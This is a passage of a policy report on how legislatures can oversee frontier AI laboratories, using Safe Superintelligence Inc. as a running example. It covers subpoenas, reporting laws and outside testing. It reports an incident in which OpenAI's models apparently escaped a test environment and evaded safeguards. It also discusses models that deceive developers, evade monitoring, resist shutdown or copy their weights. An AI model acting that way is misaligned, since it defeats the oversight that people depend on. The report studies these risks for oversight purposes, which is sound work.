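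In *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), a group that ran coffee houses for soldiers opposed to the Vietnam War sued to block a Senate subcommittee's subpoena for its bank records. The group lost because the Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over their legislative work. SSI would therefore usually have to refuse a subpoena and risk contempt before a court heard its objections. The Court also said that a valid inquiry needs "no predictable end result", so Congress could investigate a project even if it may come to nothing. But *Eastland* took five years from subpoena to judgment, so even a weak lawsuit can cause a long delay.

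Judges rarely question members' motives, but a careful chair still connects each question to possible legislation. Scott told Nvidia's chief executive that the committee would find out "who knew what and when they knew it", which could describe a criminal investigation. The Senate Banking Committee's *Protecting America’s AI Advantage* was formally a hearing on export control oversight, and the committee writes laws on that subject.

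An individual witness has a constitutional right to refuse to give self-incriminating answers, but a company does not. A committee can override that refusal with a two-thirds vote and a court order, but prosecutors then cannot use the testimony against the witness. Offering this protection too early may therefore damage a criminal case.

### Trade secrets

A company cannot defeat a subpoena just by objecting that its research is secret, as a laboratory like SSI probably would. The laws that protect trade secrets mostly restrict disclosure to the public, and Covington's *When Congress Seeks Cos Nonpublic Info From Regulators* (2022) warns companies that even trade secrets are often not immune from congressional investigators.

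The request must come from a member acting for a committee, as *Ashland Oil, Inc. v. FTC* shows. In 1975 Congressman John Moss asked the FTC for data on natural gas reserves, and the agency refused because the data contained trade secrets. Five days later he asked again as chairman of an oversight subcommittee, and the agency agreed. Ashland sued to stop the transfer, but in 1976 the courts allowed it, presuming that a committee would handle the data responsibly.

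The status of privileges such as lawyer–client confidentiality is less settled. The Congressional Research Service advises that committees can decide whether to accept them. But Crowell & Moring's *Protecting Sensitive Data During Congressional Inquiries* quotes Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote in 2020 that people under subpoena "have long been understood" to keep such privileges. His remark did not decide the case, so a committee and a company can both claim support for their views.

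Committees protect sensitive material mostly by agreement. Staff can read documents at the company's office, accept copies with technical details blacked out, or take testimony in a closed session. POGO, a watchdog group, also lists non-disclosure agreements and locked storage. None of these fully protects the company, because the Constitution prevents it from suing a member who reads its secrets aloud in the chamber. The committee's most reliable safeguard is to avoid collecting secrets it does not need.

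### A document request for a company without a product

The request below is for a company such as SSI. The covering letter should say that the committee is considering legislation on reporting, testing and licensing for advanced AI. It should define "model" to include unreleased models, and explain that "sufficient to show" lets the company send a few documents that establish a fact instead of every email about it.

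| Request | Reason |
|---|---|
| **1. Planned training runs.** Documents sufficient to show the date, location and estimated FLOP of every run above 10^25 FLOP that the company has completed, started or planned for the next 12 months. | The committee can tell whether California's law applies and how soon the next large run will begin. |
| **2. Compute contracts.** Every contract worth more than $50 million to buy, rent or receive computing, with delivery dates. | The committee can check the company's stated plans against its hardware orders, and suppliers can confirm the figures. |
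| **3. Safety tests.** Results of tests for hacking, help with weapons, deception and resistance to shutdown, including unfinished tests, and any written rule on which results would stop the work. | Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model, and managers under pressure could change an unwritten rule. |
| **4. Internal use.** Documents sufficient to show which models staff use for research, which networks those models can reach and who can shut them down. | A model can cause harm before release, when few laws apply. |
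| **5. Investor rights.** Agreements that give an investor a board seat, a veto, access to research or payments tied to milestones. | These agreements show who can change the company's plans and what progress it has promised. |
| **6. Incident records.** A record of every occasion when a model gained access it should not have had or evaded monitoring, with the date when staff first noticed. | The number of incidents shows whether a problem recurs, and the dates show how quickly staff found it. |

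The second and fifth items should arrive within days, because the company already has the signed contracts. The committee can send the same two requests to Nvidia and compare the answers. If SSI had no documents for the third item, the committee would learn that a company with safety in its name had not recorded any such tests.

The request leaves out model weights, source code and training methods. Hawley's request to OpenAI covered source code, which may help explain how models escaped a test environment. But SSI has had no known incident to reconstruct, and a leak of its methods would do permanent damage.

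### Hawley's inquiry into OpenAI

On 9 September 2026, Hawley sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions about the Hugging Face breach, with a deadline of 1 October. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), he asked for a timeline with exact times, a list of every model involved and the reasons for continuing tests after early signs of trouble. He also asked for internal communications, logs and the agreements governing the work of OpenAI's outside auditors.

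In a brief public response, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had already investigated and published a detailed report (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Neither the company nor Hawley appears to have published answers to the 16 questions since. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (2026) notes that companies often answer such letters with documents that reveal nothing, but argues that OpenAI's own report made evasion harder because the remaining questions were now specific, such as who authorised the tests to restart on 8 July.

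An earlier voluntary request from House Democrats had produced little information. They sent OpenAI 23 questions on 10 August, and it replied on 31 August by referring them to a conference talk, a blog post and reports by outside researchers. Representative Greg Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and listed nine matters it left open. For example, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote "earlier training and evaluation activities" in May and June, but did not say how many times its models had reached the internet without permission. Casar could only set another deadline, because he was in the minority.

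It is hard to credit Hawley's letter with any change at OpenAI, because the company had paused some training and announced closer monitoring before he wrote. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the FTC sent both companies compulsory demands for documents in October. But that investigation had begun in the summer.

The inquiry may have had more effect on Congress. It made scrutiny of OpenAI bipartisan, and within a week Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on S. 2938, their bill for federal testing of advanced AI. They cited the incidents in their letter to congressional leaders, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The Speaker, Mike Johnson, signalled that the House would not act before the election, and the bill is still pending.

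### The Nvidia hearings

Congress went further with Nvidia. In early December, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced questions about how restricted chips had reached China. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, was under investigation for suspected chip smuggling.

Leaders of two House committees questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December, according to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*. They questioned Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, on 2 December, and the Senate Banking Committee held its public hearing on 3 December. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang most often answered that he did not recall or did not know (KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026)). Lawmakers said Teter had contradicted Huang. For instance, Teter reportedly said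 that Alice Huang had asked for a job at Nvidia, which Jensen Huang had not mentioned. Only the lawmakers' accounts of these sessions are public, but those accounts suggest that questioning senior people separately is useful.

At the public hearing Huang conceded that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them. The senators also voted to subpoena the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

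Government records had already given the public more precise information. Lau and colleagues report that in November Mast released licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None of the chips had shipped as of May. A committee investigating SSI may likewise learn more from Nvidia's delivery schedules than from a day with Ilya Sutskever.

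Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling* reports that Nvidia has appointed a chief compliance officer and a vice-president of global intelligence, both new posts, set up a board committee on national security and developed software to detect diverted chips. The company announced some of these measures before Huang testified, so the prospect of a hearing may have influenced it as much as the hearing itself. The scandal had also cut Nvidia's market value by more than $1 trillion, which gave the board its own reasons to act.

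The outcome is less encouraging for an inquiry into a private laboratory. Nvidia was easier to pressure because it has public shareholders, must obey existing export laws and has a famous chief executive. SSI is comparable only in the fame of its chief executive.

### An Australian inquiry

Legislatures outside the United States have less leverage over American developers. In 2024 an Australian Senate committee on the adoption of AI questioned Amazon, Google and Meta about how they used Australians' data to train models. In its report that November, the committee complained that the companies had not answered directly. It made 13 recommendations, including a dedicated law on high-risk AI that would cover general-purpose models. In December 2025 the Australian government chose to rely mainly on existing laws instead.

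An Australian committee can summon a company's local staff, but they may know little about model training in California. SSI has no known office in Australia, so the committee could do little more than invite SSI to testify. The committee could still question a local data-centre company that rented computing power to SSI.

### Clonaid and the cloning hearing of 2001

Congress has investigated a speculative venture before. Clonaid, a company linked to the Raëlian religious movement, said it would clone a human being. On 28 March 2001 an oversight subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee heard from Clonaid's scientific director, Brigitte Boisselier, and from Panos Zavos, a fertility specialist with similar plans. Rudolf Jaenisch, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described how often cloned animals died or had severe defects.

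An official of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told the subcommittee that nobody could legally attempt human cloning in the United States without the agency's permission, and that it would not give permission while the safety questions remained open. FDA investigators visited Clonaid's laboratory in West Virginia that spring, and Boisselier agreed not to attempt human cloning in the United States until the law was clear. The House passed a ban in July by 265 votes to 162, but the Senate never did. In December 2002 Clonaid announced that a cloned baby had been born, but it has never provided proof.

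Members of Congress took Clonaid seriously without having to decide whether it could succeed, and the inquiry required few resources. It also gave a weak company national publicity. The FDA's visit to the laboratory did more to restrain Clonaid than the hearing did, and the FDA could make that visit because it already claimed authority over the work. No federal agency has comparable authority over SSI's training runs, so after a similar hearing today, there might be no one able to carry out an inspection.

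The scientific evidence was also stronger in 2001. Jaenisch could point to hundreds of failed animal experiments. Nobody has built even a crude superintelligence that could be used to estimate the danger, so a committee today would have to rely on tests of weaker models and on what employees report.

### Protection for employees who report risks

Employees may be the only people outside management who know what a secretive laboratory is doing. An SEC rule bars even private companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency. But no general federal law protects private-sector employees who tell Congress about dangers that are legal, which include much of what worries AI researchers.

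Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which he introduced with members of both parties in May 2025, would fill much of this gap. It would protect employees and contractors who report a legal violation, a security weakness that could let someone steal AI technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to the public. They could report these problems to Congress, a federal agency or a supervisor. A worker whose employer retaliated could complain to the Labor Department and later sue for reinstatement and double back pay. Companies could not use employment contracts to remove these rights.

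California's SB 53 already bars frontier developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic risk, but it covers only staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. An engineer who only trains models may not qualify, and SSI's staff have no protection under the law until the company counts as a frontier developer.

Critics of broader protection worry that a disgruntled employee could use a safety complaint as a pretext to reveal valuable research. Grassley's bill limits that risk by protecting reports to officials and managers but not posts on social media. SSI's small size is a greater difficulty. It has about 50 employees, so managers could probably guess who had spoken to a committee. It would help if investigators interviewed many of the staff and did not reveal what had prompted their questions.

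### Technical staff and the dispute over an AI committee

Congress has few people who can judge the answers companies give it. It closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had about 140 staff, in 1995. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has built up a science and technology team since 2019, but the team serves every committee and covers every technology.

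The OpenAI breach shows how much work an investigation can involve. The agents involved had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, which would take one person about 29 working weeks to read at one minute each. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and used AI to help analyse the material, but Casar's letter points out that they could not rule out errors in the analysis. A committee could borrow specialists from a federal agency or hire consultants, but many of the best-qualified people have worked for the companies under investigation or own shares in them.

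More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. According to Lau and colleagues, its founders want it to use members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to respond quickly to incidents. The caucus can advise a committee but cannot replace one, because it is an informal group without subpoena power.

Some members want a new committee instead. Solender reported in September that Representative Ted Lieu had privately proposed to Democratic leaders a bipartisan House select committee on AI. The incoming Speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, had not ruled it out as of October, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against it to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee with the House. He then lost the Democratic leadership election on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position on the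 idea.

The requests to OpenAI illustrate the case for having a single committee investigate. Between 31 July and 10 September 2026, members of the House Homeland Security Committee asked for a briefing, Casar's group sent its questions and Hawley opened his inquiry. In the same period, Blumenthal (2026) wrote about further evidence that OpenAI's agents had evaded its safeguards, and Van Hollen asked the company to open its records to federal cybersecurity agencies. OpenAI could answer each request separately and was not compelled to answer any. One committee could combine the questions, hire specialists and issue a subpoena.

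Chairs of existing committees have reasonable objections to a new panel as well as territorial ones. The Banking Committee already understands export controls, and a new panel would need months to hire staff. Select committees often cannot write legislation. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which helped to question Huang, can only recommend it. A joint committee would need the agreement of both chambers. The best-known precedent is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, created in 1946, which had its own expert staff and could write bills. But critics came to see it as a promoter of the industry it oversaw, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

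For SSI, speed matters more than the choice of committee. An existing committee could send the six-item request in January, and a select committee could take over the file if the House creates one. If SSI refused to answer, the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations would be well placed to enforce a subpoena, because it can take depositions and use the Senate's power to sue.

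## Requiring developers to report plans, risks and incidents

A subpoena gets a committee one set of documents, which start to go out of date when the company trains its next model. A reporting law requires companies to keep supplying information without a new demand each time. It can make a company give notice before a training run, publish a safety framework or risk assessment, or tell an agency when something has gone wrong. Notice before training would be the most useful of these for overseeing SSI, which may release nothing for years, but no American law in force requires it.

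### Reports under the laws in force

A safety framework is a company's written account of how it looks for dangerous abilities in its models and what it will do if it finds them. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one and follow it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that the framework must cover independent assessments, internal governance, the protection of unreleased model weights and the response to incidents. When they release a new model, developers must also publish a transparency report giving its abilities, intended uses and restrictions, and large developers must include the results of their risk assessments.

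New York's amended RAISE Act follows California's text closely, but it requires developers to report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, which is 72 hours according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The EU AI Act states developers' duties in general terms, and a code of practice published in July 2025 supplies most of the details. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that decline, as Meta did, must show the Commission in some other way that they comply.

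| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | No notice | No notice of a run, but large developers file a statement of identity and ownership | Notice to the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP |
| Safety framework | Published and reviewed yearly | Published and reviewed yearly | Sent to the AI Office; a public summary where needed |
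| New model | Public report by the day of release | Public report by the day of release | Report to the AI Office by the day of release |
| Risks from internal use | Summary to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | Similar summary to the new office | No separate report |
| Incident | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | New office, within 72 hours | AI Office and national authorities, within 2 to 15 days depending on severity |
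| Confidentiality | Companies may redact what they publish; the public cannot request incident reports | Companies may redact what they publish | Officials must protect trade secrets |

California requires a short incident report that gives the date, a plain description, the reason the event qualifies, and whether it involved a model in use inside the company. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The European deadlines are two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

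These laws would require few documents from SSI. Without revenue, it would have to give California only incident reports and, when it released a model, a transparency report, even after a training run above 10^26 FLOP. SSI would also make the initial decision about whether an incident had happened.

### Notice before a training run

US President Joe Biden's short-lived Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" powerful models with potential military uses. The companies had to describe their current and planned training runs, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. Until Commerce set its own limits, the reporting rule covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.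 Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

The order did not explain how a company demonstrates intent. SSI announced in June 2024 that it planned to build superintelligence, but its launch statement gave no date, size or location for any training run, so officials would have learned little from it about when to expect one.

Commerce avoided the problem in the permanent rule it proposed in September 2024. A company would have reported every quarter if it was carrying out a run above 10^26 FLOP or planned to start one within six months. The department would then have sent it questions to answer within 30 days. A plan for the next six months is much easier to prove than an intention because it leaves traces in budgets and chip orders. Commerce expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or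 about 330 hours for each of 15 companies. That is eight weeks' work for one person.

Both measures relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government survey industries that matter to national defence and keeps the answers confidential. Critics said Congress never meant the act to be used to supervise AI. The White House announced in January 2024 that Commerce had begun compelling reports under the order, but the public never saw their contents. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and Commerce never issued the final rule. The reviews of advanced models in his own June 2026 order are voluntary, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). A later president could demand similar reports without a new AI statute if Congress keeps renewing the survey power.

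The European duty's two-week notification period starts when a provider knows that its model will pass the threshold. According to the Act's recitals, companies can know this before training ends because they allocate computing in advance. But the exemption for research before release weakens the duty, because a laboratory with no plans to sell in Europe can say that it has nothing to notify.

The timing differs greatly. Suppose a company's board decides on 1 March to approve a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which will start on 1 August. The company will sell the resulting model in America and Europe.

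- In Europe, if the company estimated the computation for the board meeting, its notice would be due by 15 March.
- Under the Commerce proposal, the run would have appeared in the quarterly report due on 15 April.
- In California and New York, the company becomes a frontier developer on 1 August, but it does not have to announce the run then or later.

A current bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn would require covered companies that pursue artificial general intelligence to send yearly progress reports to a new Federal AI Safety Institute, according to the Office of Senator Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. A company's aim would again trigger the duty, even if it had trained nothing large. But elsewhere the summary limits "covered entities" to those that meet thresholds set by the Federal Trade Commission, so whether SSI had to report would depend on that agency. Yearly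 reporting is also slow, since a company could complete three four-month training runs between reports.

Developers have two reasonable objections to advance notice. Plans change, and a company that fears a penalty may report runs that never happen. A government file listing the next large runs and their locations would also attract foreign spies. The Commerce proposal dealt with changing plans fairly well by requiring new reports every quarter, but any version would carry the spying risk. An agency can reduce that risk by collecting the date, size and purpose of a run but not the training method.

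### Fifty years of weather-modification reports

Federal law already requires private experimenters to report projects that may not work. Under the Weather Modification Reporting Act of 1971, anyone who modifies the weather in the United States, or tries to, must report it to the Commerce Department. Congress mainly had in mind cloud seeding, in which aircraft or ground burners release particles to encourage rain or snow. It passed the act while scientists still disagreed about whether cloud seeding worked.

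The Act defines weather modification as any activity performed "with the intention of producing artificial changes" in the atmosphere, which includes failed attempts but not accidental pollution. Operators report to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department. They normally file at least ten days before starting, giving the sponsor, purpose, dates, location, materials and safety precautions. They keep daily logs and send a final report within 45 days of finishing. The rules exempt small local measures such as orchard fans, along with religious ceremonies intended to change the weather. Projects do not need NOAA's approval, but an operator who knowingly fails to report risks a fine of up to $10,000.

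Established operators do file reports with NOAA. Donohue and Lamb (2025) built a dataset from 832 reports of cloud seeding covering 2000 to 2025, roughly 30 a year. They had to use a language model to extract the details from scanned forms, because NOAA had collected the information for decades without making it easy to search. Even Make Sunsets, a start-up that releases balloons of sulphur dioxide to cool the planet, has reported launches to NOAA, though its first launches, in 2022, were in Mexico, where the Act does not apply.

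The compliance rate is unknown because nobody has a reliable count of unreported experiments. Unreported training runs would be harder to detect, since neighbours can sometimes see an aircraft or a balloon but cannot see a training run in a rented data centre. A $10,000 fine would also be negligible to a company with $7 billion. A reporting rule for AI would therefore need a larger penalty and a second source of information. Cloud companies could report any customer that rents enough computing for a run above the threshold, and officials could compare those reports with the developers' own.

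The Act is a good model in other respects. It defines intent by an activity, so nobody has to report merely for expressing an ambition. It also applies to individuals and small companies, and requires little beyond what an operator would have written down anyway. Under a ten-day rule, the company in the earlier example would have to give notice of its August run by 22 July. That would leave too little time to test anything, but enough for an official to phone the company and ask what safeguards were in place.

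### The FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act outline

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan has since rewritten the bill. She released a summary on 19 November, but the full text was still unpublished ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The exact wording is therefore available only for the July version.

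Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive the reports. A frontier developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one had occurred. Large frontier developers would publish a safety framework, normally send a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, and register every year. A privately held company would have to name everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it or did so in the previous five years, which would show the Commerce Department whether Nvidia's stake in SSI had reached that level.

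To count as large, a developer and its affiliates must have spent at least $1 billion on AI development and taken in more than $50 million in revenue over three years. SSI has nothing to sell, but its $7 billion would earn $50 million in interest in just over two months at the 4 per cent assumed earlier. Congress could remove any doubt about whether that interest counts as revenue by deleting the revenue test.

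Only officials who need the reports could see them, although state attorneys general could opt in to receive copies. Congress would get anonymised totals every year from 2028. The section on auditors exempts auditors' reports from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request federal records. The section on incident reports has no such exemption, so a company would have to rely on the Act's existing exemption for trade secrets to keep its report private.

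The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. California counts the theft of model weights or a loss of control as an incident only if someone dies or is injured. The July text of FRONTIER drops that condition. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would go further and cover models that "attempt to evade human oversight or resist shutdown", according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The table applies each text to an invented case in which a model under test breaks into another company's servers and injures nobody. Staff discover the break-in at 9 a.m. on 1 March.

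| Law or bill | Would the developer have to report it? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not, unless the model deceived its developer in a way that showed a much higher catastrophic risk | 16 March |
| RAISE Act | Probably as in California, whose definitions New York largely adopted | 4 March |
| EU code | Only if the model was already on the European market | 6 March |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Yes, if the developer had lost control of the model | 4 March |
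| AI Incident Reporting Act | Yes, if the model tried to evade oversight and Commerce had designated it as high-risk | 8 March |

The case resembles the Hugging Face breach, the best-known AI incident of 2026. On this reading, the breach may not have been reportable under the leading state law.

A near miss is an event that could have done harm but did not, such as when a monitoring program stops a model that is trying to copy its weights to an outside server. Near misses are useful because they are more common than disasters and have similar causes. NASA has collected reports of them in aviation since 1976 through a confidential system, and pilots who report an accidental breach of the rules within ten days generally avoid a penalty. July's FRONTIER text would miss many near misses at AI laboratories because it covers only incidents that involve an actual loss of control, stolen weights,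 serious harm or deception. Trahan's rewrite would expand incident reporting, according to a Politico account cited by Lau and colleagues. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of their own SAFE AI Act in November. To cover near misses, the bill that follows will have to define which failed attempts are serious enough to report, since laboratories routinely stop minor ones.

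FRONTIER and SB 53 have almost identical rules on deception. A developer must report a model that deceives the developer to defeat its controls or monitoring, if the behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Neither text counts deception that an evaluation was designed to provoke, because reports of it would flood the agency. Developers and regulators could disagree about when this exception applies. If a model in a hacking test hides its actions from staff, the developer could say that the test had invited concealment, and a regulator would reply that the test was meant to measure hacking.

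Any reporting duty that begins when a company discovers an incident also favours companies that do not look for incidents. A laboratory that logs everything its models do will find more deception than one that keeps few records, and will appear more dangerous. The Under Secretary could correct for this by requiring each summary of internal risk to describe the monitoring behind it.

The newest proposals cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Trahan's revised bill would make companies disclose such work and have it audited, as Lau and colleagues report. Moran's bill would make a developer report evidence that a model can by itself speed up the development of more powerful systems, and the most serious reports would reach congressional leaders within 48 hours. Under the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, from Representatives George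 Whitesides and Pat Harrigan, federal evaluators could ask how much development work AI had completed without human review, but companies could decline to take part, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*.

Human review is worth measuring. Suppose AI writes 80 per cent of the code at one laboratory and staff check all of it, while at another AI writes 40 per cent and staff check half of that. The first looks more automated, but only the second runs unreviewed AI code, which makes up 20 per cent of its total. Such reports would be especially useful from SSI, because its models may work only on its own research.

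### The preemption dispute

States wrote the American reporting duties now in force or about to start, and the industry and the White House have tried to replace them with a single national rule. In July 2025 the Senate rejected the broadest attempt, voting 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. An executive order cannot override a state law, because only Congress, or an agency using power Congress gave it, can do that. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, has made this objection to each of the administration's moves, including a Federal Trade Commission proposal to treat some state laws as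 already preempted. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado rewrote its AI law before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department.

Pressure also stopped a bill in Utah that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The White House told the state senate's majority leader in February 2026 that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate after passing a House committee without dissent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

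Several federal proposals would replace state laws. Obernolte and Trahan's discussion draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked some state AI laws for three years. The *Trahan-Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, named California laws on training data and watermarks among those it would displace. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the wording could also reach the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. July's FRONTIER Act has a clause aimed explicitly at those three states' laws, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports. Blackburn's bill has a similar clause. So does a draft that Anthropic has circulated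 in Congress, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

Trahan's November version would instead set a minimum, an approach called floor preemption. It would override weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in force.

Supporters of a single federal rule say that companies cannot sensibly follow 50 different ones. Representative Erin Houchin, who backed the June draft, warned of "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws" (MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argued at a debate on 1 December that conflicting rules burden small businesses most and may drive some services out of a state. The CCIA's economist estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035.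 But $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that depends on the assumption that AI would spread faster through the economy, and the estimate concerns state AI laws of every kind. It is poor evidence about frontier reporting laws, which cover a handful of companies and share much of their wording.

Those laws also overlap less than the word "patchwork" suggests. SB 53 lets California's emergency office accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule, so Congress could remove most of the double reporting by adopting such a rule, without displacing state laws. The industry's concern about future laws is stronger, because later frontier bills may not copy California's. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

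State lawmakers reply that they acted because Congress had not. In June, 203 of them from 42 states opposed the three-year freeze. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, the Republican sponsor of the Utah bill, as saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states. Safety groups object mainly to what the draft offers in return for preempting state laws. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

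July's bill falls short of that standard in protecting employees. Anyone may send the Under Secretary a confidential incident report, but an engineer who does so could lose their job because the bill drops the June draft's protection against retaliation, as the essay *Congress moves at tech pace* points out.

The essay also warns that courts might strike down the federal reporting duties but leave the ban on state laws standing. The risk is real, because in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and policed hate speech and disinformation. The court found that those parts probably compelled speech on controversial subjects. Reports on stolen model weights are more factual, so a duty to file them is easier to defend. Congress could still guard against the problem by adding a sentence that lifts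 the ban on state laws if a court strikes down the federal duties.

A federal floor would leave states some power but would create disputes about which law protects more. Suppose a state required reports within 48 hours, but only when someone was hurt, while the federal law allowed 72 hours and covered every loss of control. The state law would be stricter on timing but weaker on coverage, so judges would have to decide whether to compare the laws clause by clause or as a whole, unless Congress told them which.

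The July bill would give SSI stricter incident-reporting duties than it would have under California law, because the deadline is shorter and a loss of control would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt. The bill would not add a requirement to give notice before a training run. The July clause would probably stop a state from requiring such notice, while Trahan's floor would let California add the requirement next year.

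## Arranging outside tests and audits

Reporting laws let a company describe its own work, and officials may struggle to tell a thorough report from a careless one. To check a report, they need an independent evaluator, an outside person or organisation that tests the company's models or audits its safety practices.

A test measures what a model does under set conditions. An evaluator might have a model attack a simulated office network 20 times and count how often it takes control. An audit examines the company's conduct, such as whether staff followed the published safety framework, who could copy the model's weights and what managers did after an alarm. Governments need both, because a well-run laboratory can still train a dangerous model, and a weak model can pass every test even if the laboratory is badly run and leaves the weights unprotected.

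### Steps in a test or audit

If SSI agreed to let outsiders test an unreleased model for hacking skills, the agency arranging the test should choose the evaluator, since SSI would have a reason to prefer a lenient one. Nvidia, Alphabet and Andreessen Horowitz own part of SSI, so the agency should rule out evaluators who depend on those firms for money.

An evaluator needs more access than an ordinary customer account provides. These accounts usually include filters that block dangerous requests, but a thief who stole the model's weights could remove the filters, so the evaluator needs to test a version without them. The evaluator also needs enough computing power for long tasks and permission to read the model's written reasoning. An auditor needs logs, contracts and private interviews with staff.

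Before anyone runs the model, the agency should write down the questions, the number of attempts and the result that would cause concern. Otherwise the company can call a bad result unfair afterwards, or the evaluator can keep testing until something alarming turns up. The number of attempts matters most for rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in a share p of its tasks, the chance that n independent tests all miss it is:

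Chance of missing it = (1 − p)^n

If a behaviour occurs once in 1,000 tasks, 100 tests would miss it about 90 per cent of the time. An evaluator would need about 3,000 tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A laboratory that gave the same model 10,000 tasks a day would encounter it about ten times a day.

To protect secrets, the evaluator can work on the company's computers without taking copies of the weights or training code. Findings that would help an attacker should go only to officials. Any confidentiality agreement must let the evaluator tell the regulator everything, including what access the company refused.

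The company should have a short period, perhaps two weeks, to correct factual mistakes in the report, but should not be able to edit the conclusions. The agency then agrees a deadline for each repair and arranges a second test. That test needs new tasks, because the company could have trained its model on the old ones. If the company refuses to make repairs, only a regulator with the power to order them can take further action.

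### Testing by governments

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models for national security risks before release, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The UK's AI Security Institute does similar work and also studies how well developers' safeguards hold up and whether models might escape control.

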